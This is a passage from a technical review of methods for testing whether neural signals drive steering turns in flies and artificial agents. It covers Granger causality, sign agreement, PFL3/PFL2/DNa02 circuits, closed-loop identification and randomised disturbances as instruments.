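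Autocorrelation usually makes a signal seem to predict turns further ahead than it does, as in the one-step example. It also makes false peaks more likely. Two slow, unrelated signals often correlate by chance at some lag, and a search from minus one to plus one second in 10 ms steps covers 201 lags. Researchers can estimate how high chance peaks get by using the same random time shifts they use to test decoders.

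### Granger causality

Turns are autocorrelated too, so a signal may predict the next turn only because it reflects the last one. The economist Clive Granger proposed a test in 1969 that takes this into account. It compares two regressions:

$$u_t = \sum_{k=1}^{p} a_k\, u_{t-k} + \varepsilon_t,$$

$$u_t = \sum_{k=1}^{p} a'_k\, u_{t-k} + \sum_{k=1}^{p} b_k\, s_{t-k} + \eta_t.$$

A Granger causality test compares two regressions. The first predicts the turn from the previous $p$ turns, and the second also uses the previous $p$ values of the signal. The signal "Granger-causes" the turn if the second regression predicts significantly better. A common measure of the improvement is $\ln(\operatorname{Var}\varepsilon / \operatorname{Var}\eta)$, where $\varepsilon$ and $\eta$ are the errors of the first and second regressions. It is zero if the signal adds nothing.

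For steering, both regressions should also include the past goal bearing and whatever the agent could sense. These terms substitute for holding the heading and the scene fixed. They also address the case of the weaving fly, because a cell that passively follows the goal bearing adds nothing to a regression that already includes it.

Even a cell that drives the turn adds no information beyond the bearing if its activity follows the bearing perfectly. The test can detect a cell that drives the turn only if the cell's activity varies in ways the bearing doesn't explain.

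Smoothing is especially harmful here because a filter that averages over past and future values mixes later data into earlier time points. The regressions can then predict a turn partly from the turn itself. Unsmoothed data, or filters that use only past values, are safer.

### A signal that leads the turn and does nothing

Even a perfect result on this test doesn't establish causation. Suppose a hidden input $z$ takes the value +1 (left) or -1 (right) at random at each step. It reaches the signal after one step and the motor system after three, by separate routes:

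$$s_t = z_{t-1}, \qquad u_t = z_{t-3}.$$

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden input $z$ | +1 | -1 | -1 | +1 | +1 | -1 | +1 |
| Signal $s$ | | +1 | -1 | -1 | +1 | +1 | -1 |
| Turn $u$ | | | | +1 | -1 | -1 | +1 |

Every turn equals the signal two steps earlier, so their cross-correlation is 1 at a lag of two steps. Past turns don't help predict the next one because the input is random, but adding the signal's past reduces the prediction error to zero, which is the best possible result on the Granger test.

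Now suppose an experimenter holds the signal at zero throughout. The turns don't change, because the signal played no part in causing them.

In a second system, $z$ reaches the signal after one step, and the signal drives the turn two steps later. This system produces exactly the same table, but clamping the signal at zero would stop the turns. Researchers cannot distinguish the two systems by recording only the signal and the turns, however much data they collect. If they could also measure $z$ and add it to the regressions, they would find that the signal's past contributes nothing further in either system, because in the second the signal copies $z$ perfectly. They would still need to change the signal to tell the systems apart.

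In an animal, the signal that produces a turn must pass through the nerve cord and muscles and, on a treadmill, move the ball. A side branch of that signal that stays within the brain often has a shorter route, so activity there will often come before the turn even if it has no influence on the turn.

### What "before" means in a network

The order of events in an artificial network is known exactly. Within a time step, the layers compute one after another, and the last one produces the action. A unit can therefore influence the action during that step, but not the layers before its own.

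This makes influence possible but doesn't show that it occurs. Suppose the last hidden layer has two units, $p$ and $q$, and the network's preference for left over right is

$$2p + 0q.$$

If $q$ equals the goal bearing, a probe can read the bearing perfectly from $q$, and the network always computes $q$ before it acts. But changing $q$ doesn't affect the action at that step. In a larger network, the same can happen with a pattern spread over many units if the output weights cancel its effect.

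The agent that searches for the place shown in a picture uses a recurrent network. At each time step, the network computes a hidden state $h_t$, and the agent then selects the action $a_t$ from it. Any signal decoded from $h_t$ therefore precedes $a_t$ by construction, so this order is not evidence that the signal affects the action.

The signal could also affect later actions. The state $h_t$ feeds into $h_{t+1}$, where $q$ could change $p$ and so affect the next action. An experimenter who changes $q$ at one step should therefore check the actions at several later steps.

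The regression also has to include past actions as predictors, because a recurrent network can store them. This agent turns 10° at a time, so a 90° left turn takes nine consecutive left actions. A unit that only stores the previous action correctly predicts eight of the nine. Once the regression includes the previous action, the unit no longer improves the prediction.

The most informative steps are those where the action changes, such as the first left turn after several steps forward. A goal signal could predict that turn, whereas a record of the previous action would predict another step forward.

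Many policies sample their actions from a probability distribution. The sampling happens after the network computes $h_t$, so a decoder reading $h_t$ cannot predict the action better than the probabilities allow. If a decoder does better than that on held-out data, the recordings are probably misaligned by a step, and the decoded signal already contains the action.

### What a lead rules out

If the signal comes before the turn and measurement delays can't explain the lead, the signal can't be a copy of that turn made after it happened, or a response to the sensations the turn produces, such as the movement of the scene. It could still be a copy of an earlier turn, so the analysis must include past turns.

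A signal that comes before the turn could still be a copy of the motor command. DNa02 becomes active about 150 ms before the measured turn. If a copy of its activity reached another part of the brain 20 ms later, that copy would still come about 130 ms before the turn without having helped to choose it. To rule this out, researchers need to show that the signal comes before the command itself, ideally by recording both at once with the same method.

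Even if the decoded signal comes before the turn command, it may not drive the turn. A common cause could produce both, as in the example with the hidden input, or the signal could reflect a plan that the agent doesn't use. Two parts of an agent might each work out which way to turn, with only one controlling the movement. The unused plan could appear first and match every turn.

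## Do its sign and size match the turn?

A signal that drives turns should indicate the side the agent turns to, and a stronger signal should usually go with a faster turn. Researchers can check both with the same recordings they use to measure timing.

### Sign agreement and chance

Sign agreement is the share of turns toward the side of the decoded goal bearing. For example, if the decoded bearing is +25° (to the left) and the agent then turns left, the two agree.

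The chance level is often above 50%. Suppose the signal indicates left 80% of the time and the agent turns left 80% of the time, but the two are independent. Both are left in 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of cases and both are right in 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%, so they agree 68% of the time. If the signal indicates left with probability $p$ and the agent turns left with probability $q$, chance agreement is

$$pq + (1-p)(1-q).$$

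Economists face the same problem when they forecast whether a price will rise or fall. *A Simple Nonparametric Test of Predictive Performance* (Pesaran and Timmermann, 1992) derives a test of whether forecasts get the direction of change right more often than chance. The Python library statsmodels implements it with the formula above.

Another way to deal with the problem is to use balanced accuracy, which averages the share of left turns for which the signal indicated left and the share of right turns for which it indicated right. In the example, these shares are 80% and 20%, so balanced accuracy is 50%. A signal that is independent of the turns scores 50% on average, however uneven the split between left and right turns.

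Both measures need independent turns. A camera that takes 60 images per second records a one-second turn 60 times, but it is still one turn. Researchers should count it once, or estimate the chance level by shifting the signal in time.

### Bearings near 0° and 180°

When the goal is almost straight ahead, a small decoding error reverses the sign. If the decoder's errors have a standard deviation of 10°, it gets the side wrong 31% of the time when the true bearing is 5°, but only 2% of the time when the bearing is 20°. A small error also reverses the sign when the goal is almost directly behind the agent. An error of 10° turns a bearing of 175° into 185°, which wraps to -175°.

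One remedy is a dead zone, which leaves out trials where the decoded bearing is within, say, 10° of 0° or 180°. Researchers should set its width from the decoder's error on held-out data before they look at the turns. Otherwise they could pick whichever width gives the best agreement.

An agent that steers well spends most of its time near 0°, so a dead zone discards much of the data. If the agent's headings have a standard deviation of 15° around the goal, a 10° dead zone removes half the data, including most of the small corrections that keep the agent on course.

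### The steering curve

Sign agreement ignores how fast the agent turns. A steering curve includes this by plotting average turning speed against goal bearing, with left positive on both axes. The simplest curve for a steering agent is a sine,

$$\omega = k \sin\beta,$$

where $\omega$ is the turning speed, $\beta$ the goal bearing and $k$ a constant. While the goal direction stays fixed, each degree the agent turns left reduces the bearing by one degree, so $d\beta/dt = -k\sin\beta$.

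This curve is zero at two bearings. The zero at the goal is stable because, if the agent drifts until the goal is 5° to its left, it turns left and the bearing shrinks. The zero opposite the goal is unstable because at a bearing of 175° the agent also turns left, which takes it further from 180°. Hulse and colleagues (2021), in *A connectome of the Drosophila central complex reveals network motifs*, predicted both points from the wiring of the fly's brain.

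The slope of the curve at the goal is the gain. With a gain of 2 per second, an agent 10° off course turns back at about 20° per second. For an agent that moves in steps, the gain is the fraction of the bearing it corrects at each step. A gain of 0.5 halves the bearing every step. A gain of 1.5 overshoots, so a bearing of 20° becomes -10° and then +5°. With a gain above 2, each overshoot is larger than the last.

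*Lateralised memory networks may explain the use of higher-order visual features* cites evidence that ants also turn faster when they are further off course, with the speed of a corrective turn proportional to the angular error when the turn begins. The paper presents this as a sign that the ant estimates the size of the turn in advance. That estimate could be a control error or a planned turn, since both would have the right size before the ant moves.

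### How PFL3 cells produce the curve

In the fly, the sine comes from the way PFL3 cells compare heading with goal. Westeinde and colleagues model heading and goal as cosine patterns of activity across columns of cells. The left and right PFL3 populations receive the heading pattern shifted by 67.5° in opposite directions, and each adds it to the same goal pattern. With angles increasing anticlockwise, the totals are

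$$L = \sum_j f\big(\cos(H + 67.5^\circ - h_j) + \cos(G - h_j)\big),$$

$$R = \sum_j f\big(\cos(H - 67.5^\circ - h_j) + \cos(G - h_j)\big),$$

where $h_j$ is the direction assigned to column $j$ and $H$, $G$ and the nonlinear function $f$ have the same roles as before. The turn command is $L - R$.

The sum of the two patterns is tallest when their peaks coincide. The nonlinearity raises the peak more than it lowers the trough, so a taller pattern gives a larger total.

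If squaring again stands in for $f$, the averages per cell are

$$L = 1 + \cos(\beta - 67.5^\circ), \qquad R = 1 + \cos(\beta + 67.5^\circ),$$

and the difference is

$$L - R = 2\sin 67.5^\circ \sin\beta \approx 1.85 \sin\beta.$$

Two directions in the world have become a command to turn left or right. The size of the shift affects the curve's height but not its shape. Hulse and colleagues had assumed a 90° shift, which would give $2\sin\beta$.

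The table gives these values for several bearings, along with the total for PFL2 cells, whose heading pattern is shifted by 180°.

| Goal bearing | Left PFL3 | Right PFL3 | Left minus right | PFL2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1.38 | 1.38 | 0 | 0 |
| 30° | 1.79 | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.13 |
| 90° | 1.92 | 0.08 | 1.85 | 1.00 |
| 150° | 1.13 | 0.21 | 0.92 | 1.87 |
| 180° | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0 | 2.00 |

Recordings support the PFL3 part of the model. Mussells Pires and colleagues imaged the cells' endings and found that activity on each side peaked when the fly faced about 70° away from its goal. Westeinde and colleagues found that the difference in activity between the two sides varied roughly as the sine of the fly's heading error and predicted its turning speed. Their flies also had the indicator in PFL2 cells, but the summed signal was strongest near the goal, where PFL2 activity is weakest, so the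 signal probably came mostly from PFL3.

Electrode recordings also suggest that the nonlinearity comes from the conversion of voltage into spikes, as Westeinde and colleagues concluded. The goal direction affected how strongly a PFL3 cell's firing rate varied with heading, but they found no such effect on its voltage.

### Fast turns opposite the goal

If turning speed follows the sine of the angle between a fly's heading and its goal, a fly facing directly away from the goal should turn as slowly as one facing it. Engineers call this problem false nulling, because a device that steers this way can get stuck pointing in the wrong direction.

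In 46 flies, Westeinde and colleagues found that rotation speed was low near the goal, as predicted, but high opposite it, contrary to the prediction. After a sudden 180° rotation of the scene, the flies turned at least as fast as after a 90° rotation.

This result depends on plotting turning speed without its sign. When an agent faces directly away from its goal, some turns go left and others go right, so their signed average is near zero even if every turn is fast. That may be why Mussells Pires and colleagues reported that a sine-shaped turning signal closely matched earlier measurements of fly behaviour. To detect false nulling, researchers need to plot the average speed as well as the signed average.

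PFL2 cells can explain the fast turns. In the model, their total activity is lowest when the fly faces the goal and highest when it faces directly away, and Westeinde and colleagues found this pattern when they imaged the cells in 33 flies. PFL2 cells excite both sides of the brain equally, but they can still affect steering through DNa03. This cell type has a copy on each side, also receives PFL3 input, and strongly excites DNa02. If DNa03 responds nonlinearly, extra input to both copies increases the difference between their responses.

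Squaring shows how this works. In the fly's wiring diagram, PFL2 cells connect to DNa03 about four times as strongly as PFL3 cells do. If $P$ is the PFL2 total, the difference between the two DNa03 cells is

$$(L + 4P)^2 - (R + 4P)^2 = (L - R)(L + R + 8P).$$

The PFL3 difference is 0.92 at both 30° and 150°. The second factor is 3.7 at 30° and 16.3 at 150°, so the command is more than four times as strong when the goal is behind the fly. Without PFL2 cells, it would be half as strong at 150° as at 30°. At exactly 180° the PFL3 difference is zero, so multiplying it has no effect, but the second factor amplifies any small imbalance due to noise and the fly turns away quickly.

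This arrangement gives a high gain for large errors and a low gain for small ones. In simulations by Westeinde and colleagues, a fly with only the direct path from PFL3 to DNa02 corrected slowly if its inputs were weak and overshot if they were strong. Adding the path through DNa03 let it steer well over a wider range of input strengths.

PFL2 cells may be only part of the explanation. Flies walk more slowly when they face away from their goal, and a slower insect may simply be able to rotate faster. In *Scanning and active sampling behaviours emerge from conserved insect neural circuits*, Freas and Wystrach (2026) had to assume this to reproduce the large turns of ants that have stopped walking. Comparing turns at the same walking speed would help separate the two effects.

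The gain also changes over time. Westeinde and colleagues found that PFL2 activity depended more strongly on the fly's error when the fly was holding a steady course, and they reproduced this by scaling all the inputs to PFL2 and PFL3 cells up or down together. The same goal bearing can therefore produce a fast turn at one time and almost none at another, so a weak correlation between the sizes of the bearing and the turn doesn't show that the bearing is unused.

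### DNa02 and the size of the turn

DNa02 activity should follow the turn more closely than the goal bearing does, because DNa02 comes after the stages that set the gain. Rayshubskiy and colleagues tested this by moving the fly's compass bump without turning the fly. They made cells that help rotate the bump sensitive to the chemical ATP and puffed ATP onto them. The fly then typically made a turn that moved the bump back toward its original position.

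The left DNa02 cell often fired a burst just before the fly turned left, but its firing didn't rise on trials when the fly turned right. In one experiment, the cell's firing rate accounted for about half of the variation in turning speed from trial to trial (R² = 0.51), and the relationship was also significant in the other experiments. When the researchers simulated an odour, DNa02 accounted for 16 to 40% of the variation in turn size.

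A recording from one side misses part of the command. When Rayshubskiy and colleagues recorded from both DNa02 cells at once in four flies, turning speed was proportional to the difference between the cells' firing rates over the whole range, even when the flies walked backward. We would expect this linear relationship from a turn command. A signal for goal bearing would have a curved relationship, because the gain depends on the bearing.

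Yang and colleagues imaged 16 types of neuron that descend from the brain to the nerve cord, and in five of them the left-right difference in activity was linearly related to turning speed. In one of these, DNb06, the cell on the right was more active during left turns. DNb06 predicts turns consistently, but its sign agreement would be far below chance if researchers assumed that activity on the right meant a right turn. Researchers should therefore determine the sign of each signal on separate data before scoring it.

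Yang and colleagues also warn that a correlation between DNa02 activity and a leg movement is weak evidence that the cell causes the movement. Some leg movements correlated with the cell's activity but did not occur when the researchers stimulated it. These correlations probably arose because a fly's leg movements are correlated with one another.

### Attractive odour and aversive heat

When a fly turns toward a stimulus, it is hard to tell whether a signal follows the stimulus or the turn. Rayshubskiy and colleagues separated the two by using simulated odour, which flies turned toward, and simulated heat, which they turned away from. The left DNa02 cell was more active when the odour was on the left, and the right cell was more active when the heat was on the left. This indicates that DNa02 activity is a turn command rather than a signal of the stimulus's direction.

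The comparison is less decisive about goal bearing, because if a fly sets a goal on the side away from the heat, its goal bearing has the same sign as the turn. The case for a command is stronger because DNa02 activity also matches turns guided by the compass, and because it has a straight-line relationship with turning speed, which a bearing would not have.

The wiring could explain the reversal. A cell called MBON32 excites DNa02 on one side and inhibits it on the other through intermediate cells. MBON32 itself receives excitation that learning can weaken and inhibition that stays fixed. Rayshubskiy and colleagues propose that an attractive stimulus excites MBON32, whereas an aversive one inhibits it because learning has weakened the excitation, so the fly turns the other way.

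### Trials that separate an error from a command copy

Most turns don't help distinguish these accounts, because an agent that steers well nearly always turns toward its goal. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 turns, 950 toward the goal and 50 away. One signal represents the goal bearing, another is a copy of the turn command, and a decoder reads the sign of each correctly 95% of the time. The decoded sign matches the turn 95% of the time for the command copy and 90.5% for the goal bearing. The copy scores higher even though it has no effect on the turns, so high agreement is not evidence that a signal is a control error.

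The two signals are much easier to tell apart on the 50 wrong turns, where the bearing signal indicates the goal's side 95% of the time and the command copy only 5%. A hundred such turns would be more useful for this comparison than thousands of ordinary corrections.

Ants often turn away from their goal when they stop to look around. Freas and Wystrach filmed desert ants at 600 frames per second and measured the quick rotations between pauses. Rotations toward the goal were larger than rotations away from it, and the difference grew as the ants faced further away. They explain this with a model in which an oscillator alternates between left and right. The oscillator sets the side of each turn, while the goal signal strengthens the oscillator's drive toward the goal and weakens its drive away from it.

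If this is right, a control error can affect every turn even when many turns have the opposite sign. The effect would show in the size of the turns, because a larger error should make turns away from the goal smaller. The evidence is indirect because Freas and Wystrach recorded the ants' movements but not their neural activity, and compared the movements with the model only qualitatively.

A turn can also look wrong simply because the agent has misjudged its heading. In the ATP experiments, the compass bump moved while the fly stayed on course, so the fly's correction took it off course. A working control error would match that turn but not the true goal bearing. Researchers should therefore calculate the bearing from the agent's internal heading signal where they can record it.

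Detours round obstacles provide another test. Suppose a wall blocks an agent whose goal is 40° to the left, and the nearest gap is 30° to the right. The agent turns on the spot in steps of 10° until it faces the gap:

| | Start | After 1 turn | After 2 turns | After 3 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bearing of the final goal | +40° | +50° | +60° | +70° |
| Bearing of the gap | -30° | -20° | -10° | 0° |
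| Next turn | -10° | -10° | -10° | 0° |

A signal for the final goal has the opposite sign from the turns and grows as the agent turns. A signal for the gap and a command copy both have the same sign as the turns, but their sizes can distinguish them because the gap signal shrinks with each turn while the command stays the same. An agent may steer by a temporary goal, so a researcher who considers only the final goal could mistake a control error for a command copy.

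Goals almost directly behind the agent also help distinguish a goal signal from a copy of the turn command. With the goal 170° to the left, an agent may turn right and go the long way round. The goal bearing then has the opposite sign to the turn until the agent has turned more than 10°, which puts the goal on its right. A command copy has the same sign as the turn from the start. Researchers therefore need to score these trials at the start of the turn and include bearings that a wide dead zone would remove.

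The size of the signal also helps distinguish the goal bearing from the PFL3 difference. In the model, the PFL3 difference is the same at goal bearings of 30° and 150°, even though the bearing is five times larger at the second. For small bearings the two are almost proportional, so testing a decoder only on small corrections can't distinguish them.

These trials can't distinguish a turn command from an exact copy of it, because the two always have the same sign and size. The evidence that DNa02 carries the command itself comes from its connections to the cells that control the legs and from experiments in which stimulating it made the fly turn.

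## Can a signal drive the turns and not correlate with them?

Tests of timing, sign and size all depend on the assumption that a signal that drives the turns will correlate with them, which can be false in a closed loop. For example, a thermostat keeps a room at 20°C by running the heater harder on cold days, so the room temperature hardly changes. The heater's output would have almost no correlation with the room temperature, even though that is the only thing the thermostat measures, and a near-perfect correlation with the outdoor temperature, which it doesn't measure.

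Steering can work the same way. An agent that steers well keeps its goal bearing near zero, and its turns offset whatever pushes it off course.

### An integrating controller

Kennaway (2013), in *When causation does not imply correlation*, simulated several simple control systems of this kind. In one of them, the output $O$ changes at a rate proportional to the control error, and the controlled variable $P$ is the sum of the output and a disturbance $D$:

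$$\frac{dO}{dt} = k(R - P), \qquad P = O + D.$$

Here $R$ is the setpoint and $k$ is the gain. For steering, $P$ is the heading, $R$ is the goal direction, $D$ is the total rotation from outside causes such as wind, and $O$ is the total rotation the agent has made itself. The error $R - P$ is the goal bearing, and the agent turns at a rate of $k$ times this bearing.

Suppose the goal direction is 0° and a gust rotates the agent 20° to the left. The agent turns right until $O$ reaches -20° and the heading is back at 0°. With Kennaway's gain of 100 per second, most of this turn takes about 0.01 seconds. The error drives the whole correction and then disappears, but $O$ stays at -20° for as long as the disturbance lasts.

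Kennaway ran the system for 1,000 simulated seconds with a fixed setpoint and a disturbance that varied randomly over about a second. The correlation was -0.999 between the output and the disturbance, 0.002 between the output and the controlled variable, and 0.043 between the controlled variable and the disturbance. Kennaway treats correlations below about 0.05 as indistinguishable from zero, because unrelated signals of this kind often reach that level by chance. Only the output and the disturbance were therefore strongly correlated, although neither directly causes the other.

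In a second simulation, the setpoint varied too, independently of the disturbance. The output correlated with the setpoint at 0.717 and with the disturbance at -0.718. Its correlation with the error was -0.002, although the error alone drives the output.

The zero comes from a general fact about rates of change. In this system the error is proportional to the rate of change of the output, and a quantity that stays within bounds doesn't correlate with its own rate of change in the long run. For a quantity $x$ with an average of zero, the covariance depends on

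$$\int_a^b x\,\frac{dx}{dt}\,dt = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(x(b)^2 - x(a)^2\big).$$

The right-hand side stays bounded however long the recording is, so its average over time shrinks to zero for any gain. Kennaway again found no correlation between output and controlled variable when the gain was 1 and the disturbance was too fast for the controller to cancel. However, the correlation of -0.999 between output and disturbance does require good control.

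### The faithfulness assumption

Kennaway's result matters for methods that infer causes from correlations. These methods usually assume the causal Markov condition, which implies that variables with no causal connection are statistically independent. They usually also assume faithfulness, which is roughly the converse. Under faithfulness, variables are independent only where the causal structure requires it, so a cause should normally correlate with its effect.

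Faithfulness has well-known exceptions. Weinberger (2023), in *Homeostasis and the Faithless Foundations of Causal Inference*, gives the example of someone who exercises to burn calories but gets hungry and eats the same number back. The exercise burns calories but has no net effect on them. The usual defence is that two effects rarely cancel exactly. *When Dependence Disappears* cites a reply by the philosopher Holly Andersen, who argues that living systems that maintain an equilibrium are especially likely to have values that balance in this way. Kennaway's examples don't depend on such a balance, because the correlation stays at zero when the gain changes.

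A researcher who assumed faithfulness could draw the wrong causal diagram for an agent in wind. The turns correlate with the wind and not with the heading, so the researcher would connect the wind directly to the turns and might look for a wind sensor. Kennaway describes the same mistake with a candle near a thermostat. The candle makes the furnace's output fall, and someone who doesn't know about the thermostat might look for a way the furnace could sense the candle.

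The problem also occurs outside engineered controllers. In *Causality and independence in perfectly adapted dynamical systems*, Blom and Mooij (2021) use the example of a bath with the tap running. If the drain widens, water flows out faster at first, but the level falls until the outflow matches the inflow again, so the outflow of the settled bath doesn't depend on the size of the drain. They show that causal discovery algorithms can get the direction of causation wrong when they use data from such settled systems. They suggest this as one reason why analyses of protein signalling sometimes find causal links that run opposite to the accepted ones.

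Weinberger, who doesn't cite Kennaway, agrees that such failures are widespread but argues that they do little harm if researchers use each causal model at the right time scale. After the loop has corrected for a brief gust, the gust no longer affects the heading, so a model of settled behaviour can leave it out. This is a good defence of causal models in general, but it helps less with goal signals, because whether a signal is upstream of the next turn depends on what happens before the loop settles.

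### A loop that can reverse the sign

In Kennaway's controller, the total rotation doesn't correlate with the goal bearing, but the turning speed does, perfectly. A researcher who compared the right quantities would find the link. Random variation in the turns can hide even this link, as a small loop shows. Take the goal direction as 0°, and let

$$y = u + d, \qquad u = 2e + n, \qquad e = -y.$$

Here $y$ is the heading, $d$ is a push from outside, $u$ is the turn the agent makes, and $e$ is the goal bearing. The motor noise $n$ is the part of the turn that the goal bearing doesn't cause. Each observation describes the agent after the loop has settled. The true gain is 2, so each degree of goal bearing produces two degrees of turn.

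Suppose a push rotates the agent 30° to the left and there is no motor noise. The agent turns 20° to the right and settles at a heading of 10°, with a goal bearing of -10°. Now suppose there is no push, but motor noise adds 30° to the left. The agent settles at the same heading and goal bearing, but it has turned 10° to the left. The goal bearing is therefore the same after a right turn and a left turn.

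Solving the three equations gives

$$e = -\frac{d + n}{3}, \qquad u = \frac{n - 2d}{3}.$$

If the pushes and the motor noise are independent, a regression of the turn on the goal bearing has the slope

$$\frac{\operatorname{cov}(u, e)}{\operatorname{var}(e)} = \frac{2\operatorname{var}(d) - \operatorname{var}(n)}{\operatorname{var}(d) + \operatorname{var}(n)}.$$

| Variance of pushes | Variance of motor noise | Regression slope | Correlation |
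|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.32 |
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 8 | -0.67 | -0.58 |
| 0 | 1 | -1 | -1 |

The slope is correct only when all the variation comes from pushes. When motor noise has twice the variance of the pushes, the correlation is zero, although the goal bearing still contributes to every turn with a gain of 2. With more noise than that, the agent appears to steer away from its goal, and the goal bearing and turn have the same sign less than 50% of the time. Collecting more data makes the estimate of the slope more precise but doesn't correct it.

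The -1 is a property of the world rather than the agent, because each degree the agent turns left moves the goal bearing one degree right. Turns caused by motor noise therefore change the bearing, and the regression mixes this effect with the bearing's effect on turns.

Engineers have studied this problem for decades as closed-loop identification, which means estimating one part of a feedback loop from recordings made while the loop is running. Gustavsson, Ljung and Söderström (1976), in *Identification of Processes in Closed Loop*, point out that correlation methods can return the inverse of the feedback path instead of the system being studied. The textbook *Adaptive Control* (2024) gives the negative inverse as the result for loops where noise dominates. Engineers usually know the controller and want to identify the machine it controls. In steering, the agent's controller is the unknown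 part, and the feedback path is the effect of its turns on its heading.

Enqvist's Linköping University lecture course, *Modeling and Learning for Dynamical Systems*, gives a general formula for the error at each frequency. With a misprinted minus sign in its denominator corrected to a plus, the formula reduces to the slope above for a gain of 2 and a feedback of 1.

Confidence intervals don't reveal the bias. In an exercise from Linköping University's *Computer Exercises in System Identification* (2023), students analyze 10,000 measurements from a closed loop. A standard frequency analysis produces a peak that the true system doesn't have, and the estimated uncertainty at the peak is low.

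### A randomised disturbance as an instrument

Experimenters can recover the true gain if they apply the pushes themselves, at random, and record them. In the worked loop,

$$\frac{\operatorname{cov}(u, d)}{\operatorname{cov}(e, d)} = \frac{-\tfrac{2}{3}\operatorname{var}(d)}{-\tfrac{1}{3}\operatorname{var}(d)} = 2.$$

A 30° push to the left changes the goal bearing by -10° on average and the turn by -20°, so the turn changes by two degrees for each degree of bearing. Motor noise doesn't affect either average because it is unrelated to the pushes. Statisticians call $d$ an instrument, which is a variable that changes the cause and can affect the outcome only through that cause.

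Enqvist describes a version of this ratio, calculated separately at each frequency, as the classic way to analyze a closed loop. *On Frequency Response Function Identification for Advanced Motion Control* (2020) shows that a direct estimate was clearly biased, while one based on an injected signal was unbiased because that signal was independent of the noise.

The experimenter doesn't have to eliminate or record natural disturbances, as long as they are unrelated to the imposed ones. Random decoder errors don't bias the ratio, although they would shrink an ordinary regression slope. The main drawback is lower precision. With motor noise at twice the variance of the pushes, a gain of 2 estimated from 100 independent pushes would have a standard error of about 0.4, and 1,000 pushes would reduce it to about 0.13.

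Randomisation ensures that the pushes are unrelated to the motor noise. They could be related if an experimenter rotated the scene only when the fly had started to turn left.

Randomisation can't ensure that a push affects the turn only through the goal bearing. A sudden rotation of the scene also produces visual motion, which can trigger a reflex turn in the same direction. Suppose the goal bearing has no effect and a reflex alone undoes half of every push, so that $u = -0.5d + n$. The covariances of $d$ with the turn and with the goal bearing are then both $-0.5\operatorname{var}(d)$, so the experimenter would take their ratio and estimate a gain of 1, even though the true gain is zero.

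The same assumption is even harder to meet if $e$ is a signal decoded from the brain instead of the measured goal bearing. A push could change the signal and the turn by separate routes, and the ratio would then look like a gain even if the signal did not affect turning.

The method also assumes that the push doesn't change the agent's goal and that the turn is proportional to the bearing, but the fly's steering curve is closer to a sine. *Neural Closed-Loop Identification of Nonlinear Systems with Stability and Generalization Guarantees* (2026) notes that an independent outside signal gives consistent estimates in linear loops but only reduces the bias in nonlinear ones. The bias should be smallest for small pushes near the goal, where a sine is almost a straight line.

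An imposed disturbance is not always necessary. Gustavsson and colleagues show that prediction-error methods, which fit models of both the system and the noise, can give correct estimates from an ordinary closed loop. The regressions in a Granger causality test are a simple example of these methods. Enqvist says that the noise model must be flexible enough, the data must vary enough, and the loop must contain a delay.

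These conditions can fail in ways that no amount of data would reveal. Gustavsson and colleagues describe a system whose controller always responds in fixed proportion to the output. In such a system, infinitely many combinations of parameters fit the recordings equally well, even if the researcher knows the controller exactly. Alternating between two controller settings solves the problem. In virtual reality, the experimenter sets how far the scene rotates for each degree the fly turns, and alternating between two ratios would also solve it.

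Researchers who study how people stand upright face the same difficulty, since muscles move the body and the body's movement changes what the muscles do. *Identification of the contribution of the ankle and hip joints* describes perturbing people's balance to "open" this feedback loop. Hwang, Agada and colleagues (2016), in *Identification of the Unstable Human Postural Control System*, applied four independent perturbations at once, two mechanical and two sensory, to separate the body's mechanics from the nervous system's response. Lee, Zhang and Hogan (2021), in *Identifying human postural dynamics and control from unperturbed balance*, instead try to identify balance control from quiet standing alone. They acknowledge that researchers have regarded this as inadequate because nobody can directly measure the noise inside the body.

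### Why fly recordings still show a correlation

In flies, the left-right difference in PFL3 activity does predict turning speed, and so does DNa02 activity. One reason is that these cells affect how fast the fly turns, not the total rotation it has made. Kennaway also simulated a controller like this, whose output is proportional to the error and accumulates in the environment:

$$O = k(R - P), \qquad P = D_P + \int (O + D_O)\,dt.$$

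For steering, $O$ is the turning speed, $D_O$ is a rotation speed imposed from outside, and $D_P$ is a direct shift in heading. The output correlated with the error at 1.000 but with the controlled variable at only -0.041, because the setpoint was varying. So if a fly's goal keeps changing, its turning speed can correlate strongly with its goal bearing and hardly at all with its heading.

A controller of this kind also leaves a lasting error when a disturbance persists. If wind rotates an agent at 20° per second and the agent's gain is 2 per second, the agent needs a goal bearing of 10° to hold its course. Weinberger (2025), in *Homeostasis and Causal Control*, finds a similar error in the Watt governor, which regulates the speed of a steam engine. The speed still depends weakly on the engine's load, although textbooks describe it as constant.

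Fast sampling also helps. Kennaway shows that a quantity and its rate of change look completely unrelated only if the samples are further apart than the time over which the quantity varies. With finer sampling, a plot of one against the other traces visible paths, and a correlation appears at other lags. Fast sampling also weakens the bias in the worked loop, because a turn can't have changed the bearing that came before it. A regression of each turn on the preceding bearing gives the right slope as long as the noise in one turn is unrelated to that in earlier turns. The randomness in an artificial policy's choice of action meets this condition, but a fly's tendency to veer left for several seconds doesn't.

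Delays matter mainly because they limit the gain. Kennaway found that a delay in the loop hardly changes the correlations, but the controller becomes unstable if its gain exceeds about one divided by the delay. In the PFL3 recordings, the turn followed the heading error by about 300 ms. Taken at face value, this limits the fly's gain to roughly 3 per second, compared with 100 per second in Kennaway's simulations. The fly therefore can't cancel its errors nearly as quickly as the simulated controller, so they last long enough to measure.

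A low gain leaves a larger error, which is easier to detect. Suppose pushes alone would scatter an agent's heading with a standard deviation of 30°, there is no motor noise, and the decoder's own errors have a standard deviation of 10°. In the worked loop, a gain of 2 reduces the scatter to 10°, and the decoded bearing correlates with the turn at 0.71. A gain of 29 reduces the scatter to 1° and the correlation to 0.10, although the true bearing fully determines every turn. Motor noise can remove the correlation even at a low gain. At a gain of 0.5, the regression slope reaches zero when the noise has only half the variance of the pushes.

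Fly experiments also include disturbances that no fly could cancel immediately. After Westeinde and colleagues rotated the scene by 90° or 180°, flies often took seconds to turn back, and until they did, the goal bearing was much larger than any likely decoding error. If a signal doesn't correlate with turning while a fly walks straight, researchers should check the seconds after such a rotation before concluding that the signal plays no part in steering.

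## What do disturbances show about the signal's role?

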